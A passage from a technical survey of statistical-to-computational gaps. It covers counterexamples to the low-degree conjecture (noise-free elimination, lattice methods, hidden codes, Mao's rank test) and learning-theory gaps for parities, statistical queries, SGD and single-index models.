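According to Wein, sum-of-squares, statistical query bounds and the predictions of statistical physics are also wrong about this example. Researchers mostly don't regard it as a serious failure of these methods, because a little noise removes elimination's advantage. Suppose 1% of the right-hand sides are wrong. If the unknowns in t equations cancel, the right-hand sides add up to an even number with probability ½ + ½(0.98)ᵗ. This is 98% for a matching pair, but 50.1% for a set of 300 equations, the kind of large combination that elimination relies on. For coin flips it is 50%. Elimination reports that no solution exists, which is now true whether the right-hand sides come from a noisy solution or from coin flips.

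Gaussian elimination lacks noise tolerance, the ability to keep working when a small fixed fraction of the data is randomised. Theorists believe that the problem is hard for m well below $n^{3/2}$ when a fixed fraction of the equations are wrong. Wein therefore describes $n^{3/2}$ as a "robust" computational threshold, which may be more meaningful than the true one.

### Finding a hidden vector with lattices

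Lattice basis reduction has the same weakness. Suppose someone hides a vector of n entries, each +1 or −1, in an otherwise random d-dimensional subspace, and the solver must find the vector from a description of the subspace. Low-degree polynomials need d well below √n, as Wein reports, while lattice methods succeed for every d up to n − 1. For n = 100, low-degree polynomials need d well below 10, while lattice methods work up to d = 99.

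When d is n − 1, the subspace consists of all vectors x that satisfy one equation,

$$a_1x_1+a_2x_2+\dots+a_nx_n=0,$$

with known real coefficients. The solver has to find the signs that make the sum exactly zero, and there are 2¹⁰⁰ combinations to try for n = 100. Lattice methods multiply the coefficients by an enormous number and build a lattice in which every list of whole numbers x corresponds to a point. The point's coordinates are the entries of x followed by the enlarged sum. For almost every x the enlarged sum is huge, but for the hidden vector it is zero, so the hidden vector is one of the shortest points in the lattice.

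The LLL algorithm, named after Arjen Lenstra, Hendrik Lenstra and László Lovász, repeatedly subtracts whole-number multiples of some lattice vectors from others and reorders them. In polynomial time it finds a nonzero lattice vector at most about $2^{n/2}$ times as long as the shortest one. This guarantee is very loose, but if the coefficients are scaled up enough, every lattice vector that is not a multiple of the hidden one is longer than this bound. The scaling must be so large that the solver needs to know the coefficients to more than n²/2 binary digits. For n = 100 that is over 5,000 digits, and an error in the thousandth decimal place would void the guarantee.

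Wein warns that these examples also bear on planted clique. Its usual version is noiseless too, since every edge in the clique is present. Randomising 1% of the graph's edges would leave a dense group that is no longer a clique. A method's fragility is therefore no reason to think it would fail on planted clique.

### Hopkins's conjecture

In his doctoral thesis of 2018, Samuel Hopkins tried to state precisely when the failure of low-degree polynomials implies that a problem is hard. For graphs, his low-degree conjecture compares a purely random graph with a planted one under three conditions:

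- The low-degree advantage, which measures how well polynomials separate the two cases, stays bounded up to degree $(\log n)^{1+c}$ for some fixed c above zero.
- The planted distribution is symmetric, meaning that relabelling the vertices doesn't change the probability of any graph.
- Noise replaces each edge of the planted graph, with some fixed probability ε, by a fresh coin flip.

The conjecture is that, under these conditions, no polynomial-time algorithm achieves strong detection at any positive ε. A broader version also covers slower algorithms, where degree D again corresponds to a running time of roughly $n^D$.

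The noise condition excludes Gaussian elimination and lattice methods. The symmetry condition is meant to exclude algorithms that exploit a few special vertices whose positions are known. Many standard problems, including planted clique and community detection, meet both conditions once the noise is added. A proof of the conjecture is as far out of reach as a proof that planted clique is hard, but one counterexample would disprove it.

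### Hiding an error-correcting code

Holmgren and Wein (2020), in *Counterexamples to the Low-Degree Conjecture*, showed that Hopkins's conjecture needs its symmetry condition. Their example uses an error-correcting code, which turns a message into a longer string, called a codeword, from which the message can be recovered even if some of the bits change. Any set of fewer than n/30 bits of a random codeword is distributed exactly like coin flips, so polynomials of degree below n/30 cannot distinguish a codeword from a random string. But a fast decoder can, because it corrects up to n/60 wrong bits and a random string almost never lies that close to a codeword.

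Unlike Gaussian elimination, this method tolerates noise. It fails if someone shuffles the bits, because the decoder has to know each bit's original position.

Holmgren and Wein also disproved Hopkins's conjecture for real-valued data, this time with full symmetry. A single real number has enough digits to hold both a symbol of the codeword and a label giving the symbol's position, so the codeword can be recovered even after the numbers are shuffled. Hopkins's noise replaced a few of the numbers and left the rest exactly as they were. Holmgren and Wein proposed instead adding a small random amount to every number, which erases the information in the later digits.

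An edge in a graph has no spare digits in which to store labels, so the version of the conjecture for graphs was not refuted for another five years. *The Quasi-Polynomial Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (Buhai, Hsieh and colleagues, 2025) gave a way to store the labels in the edges. The codeword consists of the values of a random polynomial, chosen so that any m − 1 of them look completely random. This polynomial is part of the hidden structure and is separate from the polynomials used as tests.

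For a million vertices, the construction uses 40 special vertices and half a million ordinary ones. Each ordinary vertex receives a random point and the polynomial's value at that point. Its edges to 20 of the special vertices encode the point in binary, and its edges to the other 20 encode the value. Coin flips determine all other edges, and a final shuffle hides which vertices are special. Any m − 1 edges then have exactly the same distribution as coin flips, where m can be as large as $n^{1-6\varepsilon}$.

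If noise resamples 1% of the edges, about two thirds of the ordinary vertices still have all 40 bits intact. A list-decoding algorithm can recover a polynomial even when many of the points are wrong, but it requires the special vertices and their order as input. The test therefore tries every ordered choice of special vertices, about 10²⁴⁰ of them for a million vertices. In general, its running time is quasi-polynomial, $n^{O(\log n)}$.

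This disproved the broader version of the conjecture, which predicted a nearly exponential running time, but not the polynomial-time version. Buhai and colleagues came close to disproving the polynomial-time version with three-dimensional tables that have two very short sides. These tables have so few special positions that trying every order takes polynomial time, but they lack the symmetry that Hopkins required.

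### Mao's rank test

In July 2026 Songtao Mao disproved the polynomial-time version for graphs. His planted graph comes from four steps:

1. Give every vertex a hidden string of bits, whose length is a constant multiple of log n.
2. Expand each string into a longer list of about $(\log n)^r$ bits, up to a constant factor. Each bit of the list is a fixed polynomial of degree at most r in the bits of the string, calculated modulo 2, where r is a fixed number of at least 3.
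3. Choose a random set of pairs of positions in the lists. For two vertices with lists u and v, and for each chosen pair of positions a and b, calculate $u_av_b+u_bv_a$. Join the vertices if the total is odd.
4. Shuffle the vertices.

Mao chooses the strings and the polynomials in advance so that no small group of lists adds up to zero modulo 2. Any set of up to about $(\log n)^{r-1}$ edges therefore has exactly the distribution of independent coin flips, so the low-degree advantage is zero up to that degree. This already exceeds Hopkins's requirement when r is 3. Yet all the randomness in the graph comes from the choices in step 3, which amount to only a power of log n bits, while the graph has about n²/2 potential edges.

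The test picks a small multiple of log n vertices as anchors. For each of about √n other vertices, it records which anchors that vertex is joined to. Every entry in the record is a polynomial of degree at most r in the vertex's hidden string, because for a fixed anchor, step 3 adds up some of the bits of the vertex's list.

At this stage there are far more records than entries per record, so some records must add up to zero modulo 2 whether or not the graph is planted. The test therefore lengthens each record with all products of up to s of its entries, where s is a small multiple of log n. In a purely random graph, the lengthened records are almost certainly independent, so no group of them adds up to zero. In the planted graph, each product is still a polynomial of degree at most rs in the hidden string. With Mao's choice of constants, there are fewer than √n independent polynomials of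 that degree, so some group of lengthened records must add up to zero. Gaussian elimination checks whether such a group exists by calculating the rank, which is the number of independent records.

A few errors can normally break elimination, but here each record depends on only a few edges. With 60 anchors and 1% of all edges resampled, about 55% of the records contain no resampled edge. With enough of these clean records, some subset of them adds up to zero, whatever happens to the other records. In the random equations, by contrast, each useful combination involved hundreds of right-hand sides, and a single error could spoil it.

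The test takes about n² steps, the time needed to read the graph, and doesn't use the hidden strings or the shuffle. It works only at sufficiently low noise rates, but that is still enough to disprove Hopkins's conjecture, which covered every positive rate. The construction is unnatural in that a program that generates these graphs has to receive the strings as part of its input. Mao proves that suitable strings exist, but nobody knows how to find them in polynomial time.

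Mao worked on the proof with OpenAI's models. GPT-5.4 responded that one of his early approaches could not be both symmetric and efficiently decodable, and several rounds of discussion with GPT-5.6 later led to the final construction. If AI systems make such searches easier, conjectures that still stand only because few people have tried to disprove them may be refuted sooner.

### Easy systems of noisy equations

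As far as anyone knows, the random equations over bits become hard to solve once some of them are wrong. Many theorists attributed this hardness to expansion, the property that every small set of equations involves many different unknowns. Suppose each equation has k unknowns, and every set of s equations, for s up to T, involves more than ks/2 different unknowns. Then some unknown appears in only one equation of the set, so the unknowns can't all cancel when the equations are added. Polynomials of degree up to T therefore fail, and sum-of-squares proofs fail up to a degree proportional to T.

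Błasiok, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Expanders Meet Reed-Muller*, constructed systems with nearly the best possible expansion that a fast algorithm can still distinguish from coin flips, even when a third of the equations are wrong. They arranged the unknowns so that the correct right-hand sides form a codeword of a Reed–Muller code. Each codeword lists the values of a polynomial over bits at every possible input, and decoders for these codes can correct many random errors.

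"Fast" here means polynomial in the number of equations, which is itself quasi-polynomial in the number of unknowns, N. To reduce the number of equations to a fixed power of N, Błasiok and colleagues need a standard but unproven conjecture about Reed–Muller codes, and the share of wrong equations has to shrink as N grows. Their systems also lack the symmetry that Hopkins's conjecture assumes, so their result casts doubt on a different belief.

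The public-key scheme that Ghosal and colleagues built from planted clique relies on a similar assumption about expanding systems of equations. The new algorithm doesn't break the scheme, because the scheme works modulo larger primes and derives its equations from a different kind of graph. But the algorithm does show that expansion alone doesn't make noisy equations hard to solve.

### Failures without hidden algebra

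Buhai and colleagues also constructed a counterexample without a hidden code. It uses random matrices whose eigenvalues all lie between −1 and 0, and planted versions with one slightly positive eigenvalue. Computing the largest eigenvalue quickly distinguishes the two kinds, even with a natural form of noise. Polynomials need a higher degree when the largest eigenvalue stands out less. If it stands out by one part in a thousand, the formula in the previous section gives a degree of about 14,000 for n = 1,000,000. In this example, the difference shrinks as n grows, and polynomials fail up to a degree of about $n^{1/3}$.

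Jia and Vijayaraghavan (2026), in *Low-Degree Method Fails to Predict Robust Subspace Recovery*, give an even simpler case. Each sample is a point in n dimensions. In the null case, the points are spread in every direction and at widely varying distances from the centre. In the planted case, a small fraction lie exactly at the centre. If n = 1,000,000, the fraction is one in a thousand and there are about 13,800 samples, then about 14 points would lie at the centre, and a program can find them by measuring each point's distance from it. Yet no polynomial of degree up to about √n/log n strongly separates the two cases.

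The method of Jia and Vijayaraghavan still works if every point moves slightly or null samples replace a fraction of the data. They conclude that low-degree polynomials handle averages and rare extreme values well but are poor at detecting a few samples clustered in a tiny region. Neither their example nor the eigenvalue example contradicts Hopkins's conjecture, because in both the numbers in the null data are not independent. But researchers often apply the low-degree method to such data too.

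### What a low-degree bound is still worth

The predictions match the best known algorithms on dozens of other problems that Wein lists. Besides those already mentioned, they include sparse regression, mixtures of Gaussian distributions, matching two correlated graphs, and optimisation problems with nothing planted. Some caution is necessary because the list contains only successes by design, with the counterexamples discussed separately, and because the best known algorithms may not be the best possible. Still, theorists studied most of these problems for their own sake, whereas they built almost all the counterexamples to defeat the predictions.

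The prediction is also a theorem in one setting, where the data is a string of bits and the planted distribution stays the same under every reordering of the positions. *Rigorous Implications* proves that if polynomials of degree about log n cannot tell such a distribution from coin flips, then no procedure can after a little noise is added, however slow it is. This holds because, under that symmetry, only the number of ones in the string can help tell the two apart. *Improved Pseudorandom Codes from Permuted Puzzles* (2025) also proves this case.

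Graphs have much less symmetry. The 10 pairs of vertices in a 5-vertex graph can be reordered in 3,628,800 ways, but relabelling the vertices produces only 120 of these. Buhai and colleagues, and separately Mao, used the remaining freedom to hide their codes. For tables of Gaussian numbers indexed by pairs, *Rigorous Implications of the Low-Degree Heuristic* proves a weaker statement. If the low-degree advantage is small and the planted data contains some noise, the signed count of any fixed pattern has nearly the same distribution with or without the planted structure, so no threshold on that count can separate the two cases. Extending this to patterns with about log n vertices, which eigenvalue methods effectively use, remains open.

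Wein still considers low-degree bounds a principled way to predict where fast algorithms stop working, for problems similar in style to those on his list. But he notes that it is hard to tell whether a new problem is similar enough, and that even a repaired conjecture would have to survive for years before anyone could trust it. Buhai and colleagues urge caution about bounds for new problems, such as those behind cryptographic assumptions, because these problems lack the decades of failed attempts that support the hardness of planted clique.

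Mao suggests that a repaired conjecture should exclude algebraic structure that a fast algorithm can still detect after noise, but nobody has found a natural condition that does this. In his graphs, as in the codes, every small part of the data is exactly random while the whole follows a short rule. A test that adds up results from small parts cannot find the rule, however many parts it uses. A low-degree bound is therefore strong evidence only when there is reason to think no such rule exists. There is such a reason for planted clique, because the graph is generated using only independent coin flips and one randomly placed clique. A hidden rule is much harder to exclude when nobody knows how the data were generated.

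## Gaps in learning a function from examples

Planted clique and sparse PCA involve finding a structure hidden in unlabelled data. Much of machine learning instead starts from a limited number of labelled examples, such as emails marked as spam or not spam, and looks for a hidden rule that predicts the label of a new input. Gaps are harder to establish in this setting because the learner doesn't have to state the rule, and any program that predicts well enough counts as a success.

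### How many examples a fast learner needs

Leslie Valiant introduced the standard model, probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, in 1984. The rule to be learned belongs to a known class, and the learner must, with high probability, produce a predictor that is wrong on at most a fraction ε of new inputs. With unlimited time, a learner can try the rules one by one until one fits the examples, and for a class of M rules about (log M)/ε examples are enough. In 1989 Blumer, Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and Warmuth pointed out that this bound doesn't limit the search time, and asked whether extra examples could make up for limited time.

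*Computational Sample Complexity* (Decatur, Goldreich and Ron, 1997) defines the computational sample complexity of a class of functions as the number of examples that suffice for a polynomial-time learner. This is never smaller than the number needed without a time limit, and for some familiar classes it appears to be much larger. One such class consists of rules over 100 yes-or-no features that are an "or" of three "ands", such as "fever and cough, or fever and rash, or headache and fatigue". Ignoring constants, a few hundred examples determine such a rule, but finding a rule of this form that fits them is NP-hard. The usual fast method rewrites the rule as an "and" of many three-part "ors", each with one feature from every term. It starts with all of the roughly one million possible "ors" and deletes each one that a positive example contradicts. The number of examples it needs grows with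 the number of possible "ors".

Nobody had ruled out a better fast learner that needed only a few hundred examples. Decatur and colleagues therefore built classes of functions with a provable gap, assuming that one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to invert, on which most cryptography depends). On most inputs, the label comes from a pseudorandom function, whose outputs are determined by a short secret string called the seed but which no fast algorithm can tell from coin flips. On a small share of inputs, the label reveals one bit of an encoded copy of the seed.

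With a 200-bit seed, an unlimited learner needs only slightly more than 200 examples, because it can try all 2²⁰⁰ seeds and keep the one that fits. A fast learner gains nothing from the pseudorandom labels, so if one input in 1,000 reveals a bit of the seed, it needs on the order of 200,000 examples. Changing that share produces a gap of any polynomial size. Decatur and colleagues also found that noise can create a gap where none existed. If a fixed fraction of labels is wrong, the number of examples an unlimited learner needs rises only by a constant factor, but for some classes the number a fast learner needs rises to nearly the square of what it was without noise.

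Simpler rules can have gaps too. Servedio's *Computational sample complexity and attribute-efficient learning* (1998) shows this with decision lists, which are chains of tests such as "if this feature, answer 1; otherwise, if that feature, answer 0". In his construction, each useful example contains an encrypted copy of a secret key and a tiny piece of unencrypted information about the rule. A learner with unlimited computation can decrypt the key from one useful example, but a fast learner has to collect the unencrypted pieces. When each step of the list may test up to k features together, about 1/ε examples are enough in principle, while a polynomial-time learner needs about nᵏ/ε. With n = 1,000 features, k = 2 and ε = 0.1, that is ten examples versus ten million, ignoring constants.

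### A gap that follows from worst-case hardness

Some gaps in learning follow from P ≠ NP, although the hardness of planted clique is not known to. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* (Blanc, Koch and colleagues, 2025) replaces Servedio's encrypted key with a logic formula. Each formula φ over n variables defines a rule. If an input consists of φ and a position i, its label is the i-th bit of an encoded solution of φ. All other inputs are labeled 0. A learner with unlimited computation reads φ from one useful example and solves it. A fast learner can wait until it has seen most of the encoded solution, which takes about n examples.

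A fast learner that needed far fewer examples could be used to solve formulas. Given a formula φ, we write down 20 inputs that contain it. We don't know their correct labels, but there are only about a million ways to label them. For each labelling, we run the learner, decode its predictions into a candidate solution, and check whether the candidate satisfies φ. One labelling is correct, so one candidate works. If the number of examples grows like log n, the number of labellings is polynomial in n. So no polynomial-time learner can succeed with that few examples unless fast randomised algorithms solve every problem in NP.

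The earlier theorem that such reductions would collapse the polynomial hierarchy does not apply to Blanc and colleagues' result. It concerns rules that no fast learner can learn from any number of examples, while theirs can be learned quickly from about n. They also have an advantage over planted clique, which has to be hard on typical graphs. A PAC learner must succeed for every rule in the class, so one hard formula is enough to make it fail. The hardness is therefore still worst-case, but over the rules rather than the inputs.

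A stronger assumption, a randomised form of the exponential time hypothesis, gives the sharper result that, for some fixed δ, learning from δn examples takes exponential time, while a constant factor more examples makes it easy. If the October 2026 claims against the hypothesis stand, this result rests on a false assumption, but the version based on NP-hardness does not.

### Data as a substitute for time

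All of these classes are artificial. *More data speeds up training time in learning halfspaces over sparse vectors* (Daniely, Linial and Shalev-Shwartz, 2013) gave the first gap for a natural kind of rule. A halfspace multiplies each feature's value by a weight, adds up the results, and answers "yes" if the total exceeds a threshold. In the paper, each example has at most three active features out of n, each with the value +1 or −1. A three-word search query is roughly such an example, with every English word as a possible feature. No halfspace has to fit the labels perfectly, and the learner's error must be within ε of the best halfspace's.

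With n = 10,000 words and ε = 0.1, about n/ε², or a million, examples are enough in principle. Daniely and colleagues found a polynomial-time algorithm that needs about n²/ε², or 10 billion, ignoring logarithms. A cruder method ignores halfspaces and memorises the most common label of every possible three-word query, which takes on the order of n³/ε², or 10¹⁴, examples. Extra data therefore lets the learner replace a slow search with simpler work, and in the extreme case with a lookup table.

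Their evidence that a million examples are too few for a fast learner comes from random 3-SAT formulas. They convert the clauses of a formula into labelled examples so that some halfspace predicts the labels well if the formula has a solution. If the formula is random, the labels are unpredictable. A fast learner that needed few examples could therefore be used to certify quickly that random formulas have no solution. Uriel Feige conjectured in 2002 that this is impossible when the number of clauses is proportional to n. The best certification algorithm known to them needed about $n^{1.5}$ clauses. Under a correspondingly stronger assumption, even $n^{1.499}/\varepsilon^2$ examples, about 100 million here, are too few for a fast learner. Their results left the range between $n^{1.5}$ and n² open.

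The gap depends on the details of the problem. If each example has at most two active features, a fast learner needs only slightly more than n/ε² examples. If some halfspace fits all the labels, the problem is easy even without sparsity.

### Six hidden bits among a hundred

The most studied gap in learning functions arises with parity functions and does not involve cryptography. Each example is a string of n random bits, and its label indicates whether the number of ones among k hidden positions is odd. The learner has to find these positions. With n = 100 and k = 6, there are 1,192,052,400 possible sets of positions.

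Any wrong set gives the correct label on half of all inputs, so each example eliminates about half of the wrong candidates. Since 2³⁰ is about 1.07 billion, roughly 30 noise-free examples reduce the list to one or two, and with 40 the chance that any wrong candidate remains is about one in 900. In general, about k log₂ n examples suffice. A computer can check all 1.2 billion candidates quickly, but the number of candidates grows roughly like nᵏ. With 10 hidden positions among 1,000 bits, there are about 2.6 × 10²³ candidates, although 80 or 90 examples still determine the answer.

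Without noise, Gaussian elimination solves the problem for every k. Each position gets an unknown that is 1 if the position belongs to the hidden set and 0 if it doesn't, so each example is a linear equation modulo 2. Slightly more than 100 examples determine the 100 unknowns, and elimination finds them in about a million steps. A gap may remain even without noise, because elimination doesn't use the fact that the hidden set is small. With 40 examples, the equations have at least 2⁶⁰ solutions, but probably only one has exactly six ones. Servedio's work on decision lists was partly about whether a fast learner can succeed with a number of examples that depends mainly on how many features matter. *Toward Attribute Efficient Learning of Decision Lists and Parities*, by Klivans and Servedio, later addressed this question for both decision lists and parities.

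If 10% of the labels are wrong, the data still determine the answer. Among 200 examples, the correct set agrees with about 180 labels, a typical wrong set with about 100, and even the best-matching of the 1.2 billion wrong sets with only about 143. But wrong labels make elimination fail, as they did for the random equations in the previous section. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) report the common belief that learning sparse parities with even very little noise inherently takes $n^{\Omega(k)}$ steps, meaning a power of n that grows in proportion to k. Michael Alekhnovich first conjectured this explicitly in 2003, and several cryptographic schemes rely on it.

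### Learning only from averages

Michael Kearns introduced statistical query learners to describe algorithms that tolerate noise. Such a learner chooses a function q(x, y) of an input and its label, with values between −1 and 1, and receives the average of q over the data, to within a tolerance τ. It never sees individual examples. Most practical methods can work this way because they estimate averages, correlations or gradients, but Gaussian elimination can't because it has to combine particular examples.

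For parities, one can prove that averages are nearly useless. With the bits and the label written as +1 or −1, every query has the form q(x, y) = a(x) + b(x)·y, because the label takes only two values. The average of a(x) doesn't depend on the hidden set, and the average of b(x)·y is the correlation between b and the hidden parity function. Any two different parity functions are uncorrelated, like perpendicular axes, so by Pythagoras's theorem the squared correlations of b with all of them add up to at most 1. Therefore b has a correlation above τ in absolute value with at most 1/τ² parity functions. For every other hidden set, the answer "zero correlation" is within the tolerance, and the learner finds out only that the set is not one of those few.

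With τ = 0.01, each query tests at most 10,000 of the 1.2 billion sets, so a learner needs about 120,000 queries. With τ = 0.001, it needs about 1,200. An average over N examples has an error of about 1/√N, so these tolerances correspond to 10,000 and a million examples, and in both cases the number of queries times the number of examples is about 1.2 billion. A statistical query learner can do no better than test the candidates in bulk. (Theorists later extended the method to distributions without labels. *Statistical Algorithms and a Lower Bound for Detecting Planted Cliques* gives a nearly optimal bound of this kind for a two-sided version of planted clique.)

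Neural networks learn by stochastic gradient descent (SGD). At each step, SGD uses a small batch of examples to estimate how each weight should change to reduce the error, then moves all the weights slightly in that direction. The estimate is an average over examples, so SGD resembles a statistical query learner. If the gradients contain a fixed amount of noise, the statistical query bound applies to any network, and learning a k-bit parity takes at least $n^{\Omega(k)}$ steps.

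Barzilai and Shamir (2026) emphasise in *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries* that SGD only imperfectly resembles a statistical query algorithm. Proofs about statistical queries allow the errors to be as unhelpful as possible, whereas the errors in SGD come from the random choice of examples. Emmanuel Abbe and Colin Sandon showed in 2020 that SGD can learn parities with a highly artificial network designed for the purpose. Barzilai and Shamir also give natural problems, including tensor PCA, where standard training does better than the statistical query bound suggests. The bound is therefore a good guide to how ordinary networks perform on parities, but it is not a proven limit on them.

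### Networks trained on parities

A small network can represent a parity function, but finding the weights is difficult. *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (2026) includes a construction with k + 1 threshold units, so seven are enough for six hidden bits. The sum of those bits takes only seven values, the label alternates from each value to the next, and each unit switches at one of them.

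Barak, Edelman and colleagues tested how long SGD takes to find the hidden bits. They used inputs of 10, 20 or 30 bits with 2, 3 or 4 hidden bits among them, batches of 1 to 1,024 examples, and 15 network designs, from a single neuron with a wave-shaped response to ordinary two-layer networks. For every combination, at least one learning rate led to perfect accuracy within 100,000 steps in at least 5 of 25 trials. Transformers, the design behind current language models, also succeeded, but only with batches of at least 16.

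The error usually stayed near 50% for most of training and then dropped suddenly. None of a million trials got lucky and succeeded early, as some would have if SGD were wandering at random until it hit the answer. The time to success depended mostly on the initial weights and hardly on which examples the network saw.

This happens because the first gradient already singles out the bits that determine the label. Take a neuron that adds up 101 bits with equal weights and outputs the sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise, and let the label be the parity of six of the bits. The gradient for each weight depends on the average of the label times the corresponding bit, counting inputs without a positive sum as 0. That product is a parity of five bits if the bit is one of the hidden six, and a parity of seven otherwise. Whether the sum is positive is slightly correlated with both, and more strongly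 with the parity of five. The averages are about 0.0000124 for the hidden bits and 0.0000007 for the others, ignoring signs. Barak, Edelman and colleagues call this difference a Fourier gap.

A single example contributes −1, 0 or 1 at random, so an average over N examples has an error of about 0.7/√N. The signal exceeds that error only after about three billion examples. In general, the signal shrinks like $n^{-(k-1)/2}$, and detecting it takes on the order of $n^{k-1}$ examples. SGD progresses steadily during the long plateau, but about as slowly as the statistical query bound suggests.

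These experiments are small. The largest has 27,405 candidate sets, and an exhaustive search would check them all in less time than any of the networks took to train. Barak, Edelman and colleagues also noticed that training time grew more steeply for larger n. The experiments show that ordinary networks adapt to sparsity without a built-in preference for it, but they do not show that networks escape the barrier.

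Later experiments have mostly used parities of similar size to study how training proceeds. *Egalitarian Gradient Descent* (2025) tests parities of 2 hidden bits among 400, 3 among 100 and 4 among 50, which have between about 80,000 and 230,000 candidates. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) uses 3 bits among 40, with a two-layer network of 1,000 units and a small transformer. Much of this work concerns grokking, in which a network first fits its training examples and only much later predicts new ones correctly. *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (2026) explains that parities suit this purpose because a network can fit a finite sample through accidental patterns in the irrelevant bits, but only the true rule works on new inputs. Other papers compare the inductive biases of different designs, meaning what each favours before it sees any data.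 *Sometimes less is more* (2026) does this for transformers and simpler networks on noisy parities.

Changing the inputs makes more difference than changing the training method. In *Learning with Shallow Neural Networks on Cluster-Structured Features* (2026), a network of 1,000 units learned the parity of three hidden bits from d measured features, which came in clusters that reflected those bits. In five repetitions of each experiment, the number of examples needed to bring the error below 5% stayed about constant as d grew. Each extra feature gave more information about the same three bits, whereas an extra independent random bit would only have added another wrong candidate. The next section explains how intermediate tasks and a well-chosen order of examples can also help.

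### Rules that depend on one hidden direction

Parities are an extreme case, because a guess that gets only part of the rule right predicts the label no better than chance. Single-index models let theorists study less extreme cases. An input x consists of d independent Gaussian numbers, and z is its coordinate along an unknown direction. The label is y = g(z) for some function g, possibly with noise. About d examples are enough to determine the direction, but a fast algorithm may need many more, depending on g.

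SGD starts from a random direction, whose overlap with the hidden one is typically about 1/√d, or 0.03 for d = 1,000. The gradient's pull towards the hidden direction is proportional to the overlap raised to the power p − 1, where p is the information exponent. This is the degree of the lowest-degree Hermite polynomial (z, z² − 1, z³ − 3z, and so on) whose product with g(z) has a non-zero average. After N examples, the accumulated pull is about $N d^{-(p-1)/2}$ and the accumulated noise along the hidden direction is about √N, so the pull is larger than the noise once N exceeds $d^{\,p-1}$. If p is 1 or 2, about d examples are enough, up to logarithmic factors. A k-bit parity follows the same formula, with k in place of p.

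A learner can often avoid this difficulty by transforming the labels first. For y = z³ − 3z, the average of y·z is 3 − 3 = 0, and the average of y·(z² − 1) is also 0, so the information exponent p is 3. But the average of y³·z is 324, so a learner that cubes the labels can find the direction as easily as if the function were nearly linear. The generative exponent, p*, is the smallest information exponent that any transformation of the labels can give. It is 1 for this function and at most 2 for every polynomial.

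For other functions, no transformation of the label helps. *Can Neural Networks Achieve Optimal Computational-statistical Tradeoff?* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example $y = z^2e^{-z^2}$, for which both exponents are 4. If the label is 0.2, then z² is either 0.26 or 2.54, with probabilities of 68% and 32%, and its average is 1. The average is also 1 for every other value of the label, and when the label is unknown. Positive and negative z are equally likely, so the label gives no information about the average of z either, and a learner has to look at fourth powers.

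For these two functions in 1,000 dimensions, the formulas give the following sample sizes, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Learner | Formula | $y=z^3-3z$ | $y=z^2e^{-z^2}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any procedure, however slow | $d$ | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| SGD that uses each example once | $d^{\max(p-1,\,1)}$ | 1 million | 1 billion |
| SGD that uses each example twice | $d^{\max(p^*-1,\,1)}$ | 1,000 | 1 billion |
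| Best fast statistical query learner | $d^{\max(p^*/2,\,1)}$ | 1,000 | 1 million |

Using an example twice helps because the first step shifts the weights by an amount proportional to the label $y$. The second step then contains higher powers of $y$, so the network in effect transforms the labels itself. Tsiolis, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2025), in *From Information to Generative Exponent*, show that this works only if the first step is large enough. With a small learning rate, the higher powers are negligible and the required sample size goes back to $d^{\,p-1}$. They also get the benefit without reusing examples, by training the second layer at a different speed from the first.

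### How close networks come to the limits

Chen and colleagues closed the remaining gap between SGD and the best statistical query learner. Their training method for two-layer networks averages the gradient over small random changes of the weights, a technique that first proved useful for tensor PCA. It needs about $d^{\,p^*/2}$ examples when p* is at least 2. In their simulations with $z^2e^{-z^2}$, the number of examples grew roughly like d², as the formula predicts. In the example above, the network still needs about 1,000 times more data than an exhaustive method. If the hidden direction has only k non-zero entries, with k well below √d, a modified version needs about $k^{p^*}$ examples.

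In a multi-index model, the label depends on several hidden directions instead of one. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Networks Learn Generic Multi-Index Models Near Information-Theoretic Limit*, proved that a standard two-layer network can learn many such rules on d-dimensional inputs from about d examples in about d² steps, up to factors that grow more slowly than any power of d. They train the first layer alone, then the second. Early on, training repeatedly multiplies each neuron's weights by a matrix estimated from the data, much like the scoring rounds that find a planted clique. Stopping after an intermediate number of rounds recovers all the directions. With too few rounds, noise still hides them, and with too many, all the neurons converge on the strongest one.

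Under their theorem, there is essentially no gap for polynomials of fixed degree in a fixed number of directions, provided that the squared projections of the inputs, weighted by the labels, reveal every direction at the start. The theorem excludes parities, where simple averages reveal nothing, and rules in which some directions become visible only after the network has learned others.

Barzilai and Shamir prove limits for unmodified SGD without using statistical queries. They compare the weights to a random walk. Each update adds a multiple of the current input to the weights, and as long as the multiples are hardly related to the hidden direction, the sum points in a random direction whose overlap with the hidden one stays near 1/√d. This is difficult to prove because the multiples depend on all the earlier examples, but they show that the comparison still holds if rare, very large updates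 don't dominate.

For a broad set of networks, SGD with a fresh example at each step needs about $d^{\,p-1}$ examples when p is at least 2. The general framework covers any network whose first operation on the input is linear, including transformers, regardless of how the other layers learn. Two-layer networks also provably cannot learn certain periodic functions, which are like parities for continuous inputs, from polynomially many examples. These results make the barrier for ordinary SGD more certain, but they do not cover reusing examples, which lowers the barrier for many functions.

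### Hardness from noise and from many features

Large exponents may be rare in practice. Defilippis, Krzakala and colleagues (2026), in *A Noise Sensitivity Exponent Controls Large Statistical-to-Computational Gaps*, point out that functions with a generative exponent above 2 are usually fine-tuned, and a small change to the function removes the difficulty. For instance, changing $z^2e^{-z^2}$ to $z^2e^{-1.1z^2}$ upsets the balance between the two possible values of $z^2$. The exponent drops to 2, and the number of examples a fast learner needs becomes proportional to $d$, although with a large constant because the imbalance is slight. Parities are an exception. Their labels have only two values, so transforming the labels does not help, and a small change to the rule leaves most of the difficulty in place.

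Defilippis and colleagues find a more robust source of gaps in functions whose generative exponent is only 2. Suppose the label is $y=\sqrt{\lambda}\,\sigma(z)+\xi$, where σ is a function that takes the same value at z and −z, ξ is noise of variance 1, and λ is small. They define the noise sensitivity exponent β as the smallest whole number for which the average of $\sigma(z)^{\beta}(z^2-1)$ is not zero. If β is 1, the labels themselves reveal the direction. If β is 2, the learner has to square them, and squaring shrinks an already weak signal from √λ to λ. The number of examples a fast learner needs is proportional to one over the square of the signal, which gives

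$$N_{\text{statistical}}\approx\frac{d}{\lambda},\qquad N_{\text{fast}}\approx\frac{d}{\lambda^{\beta}}.$$

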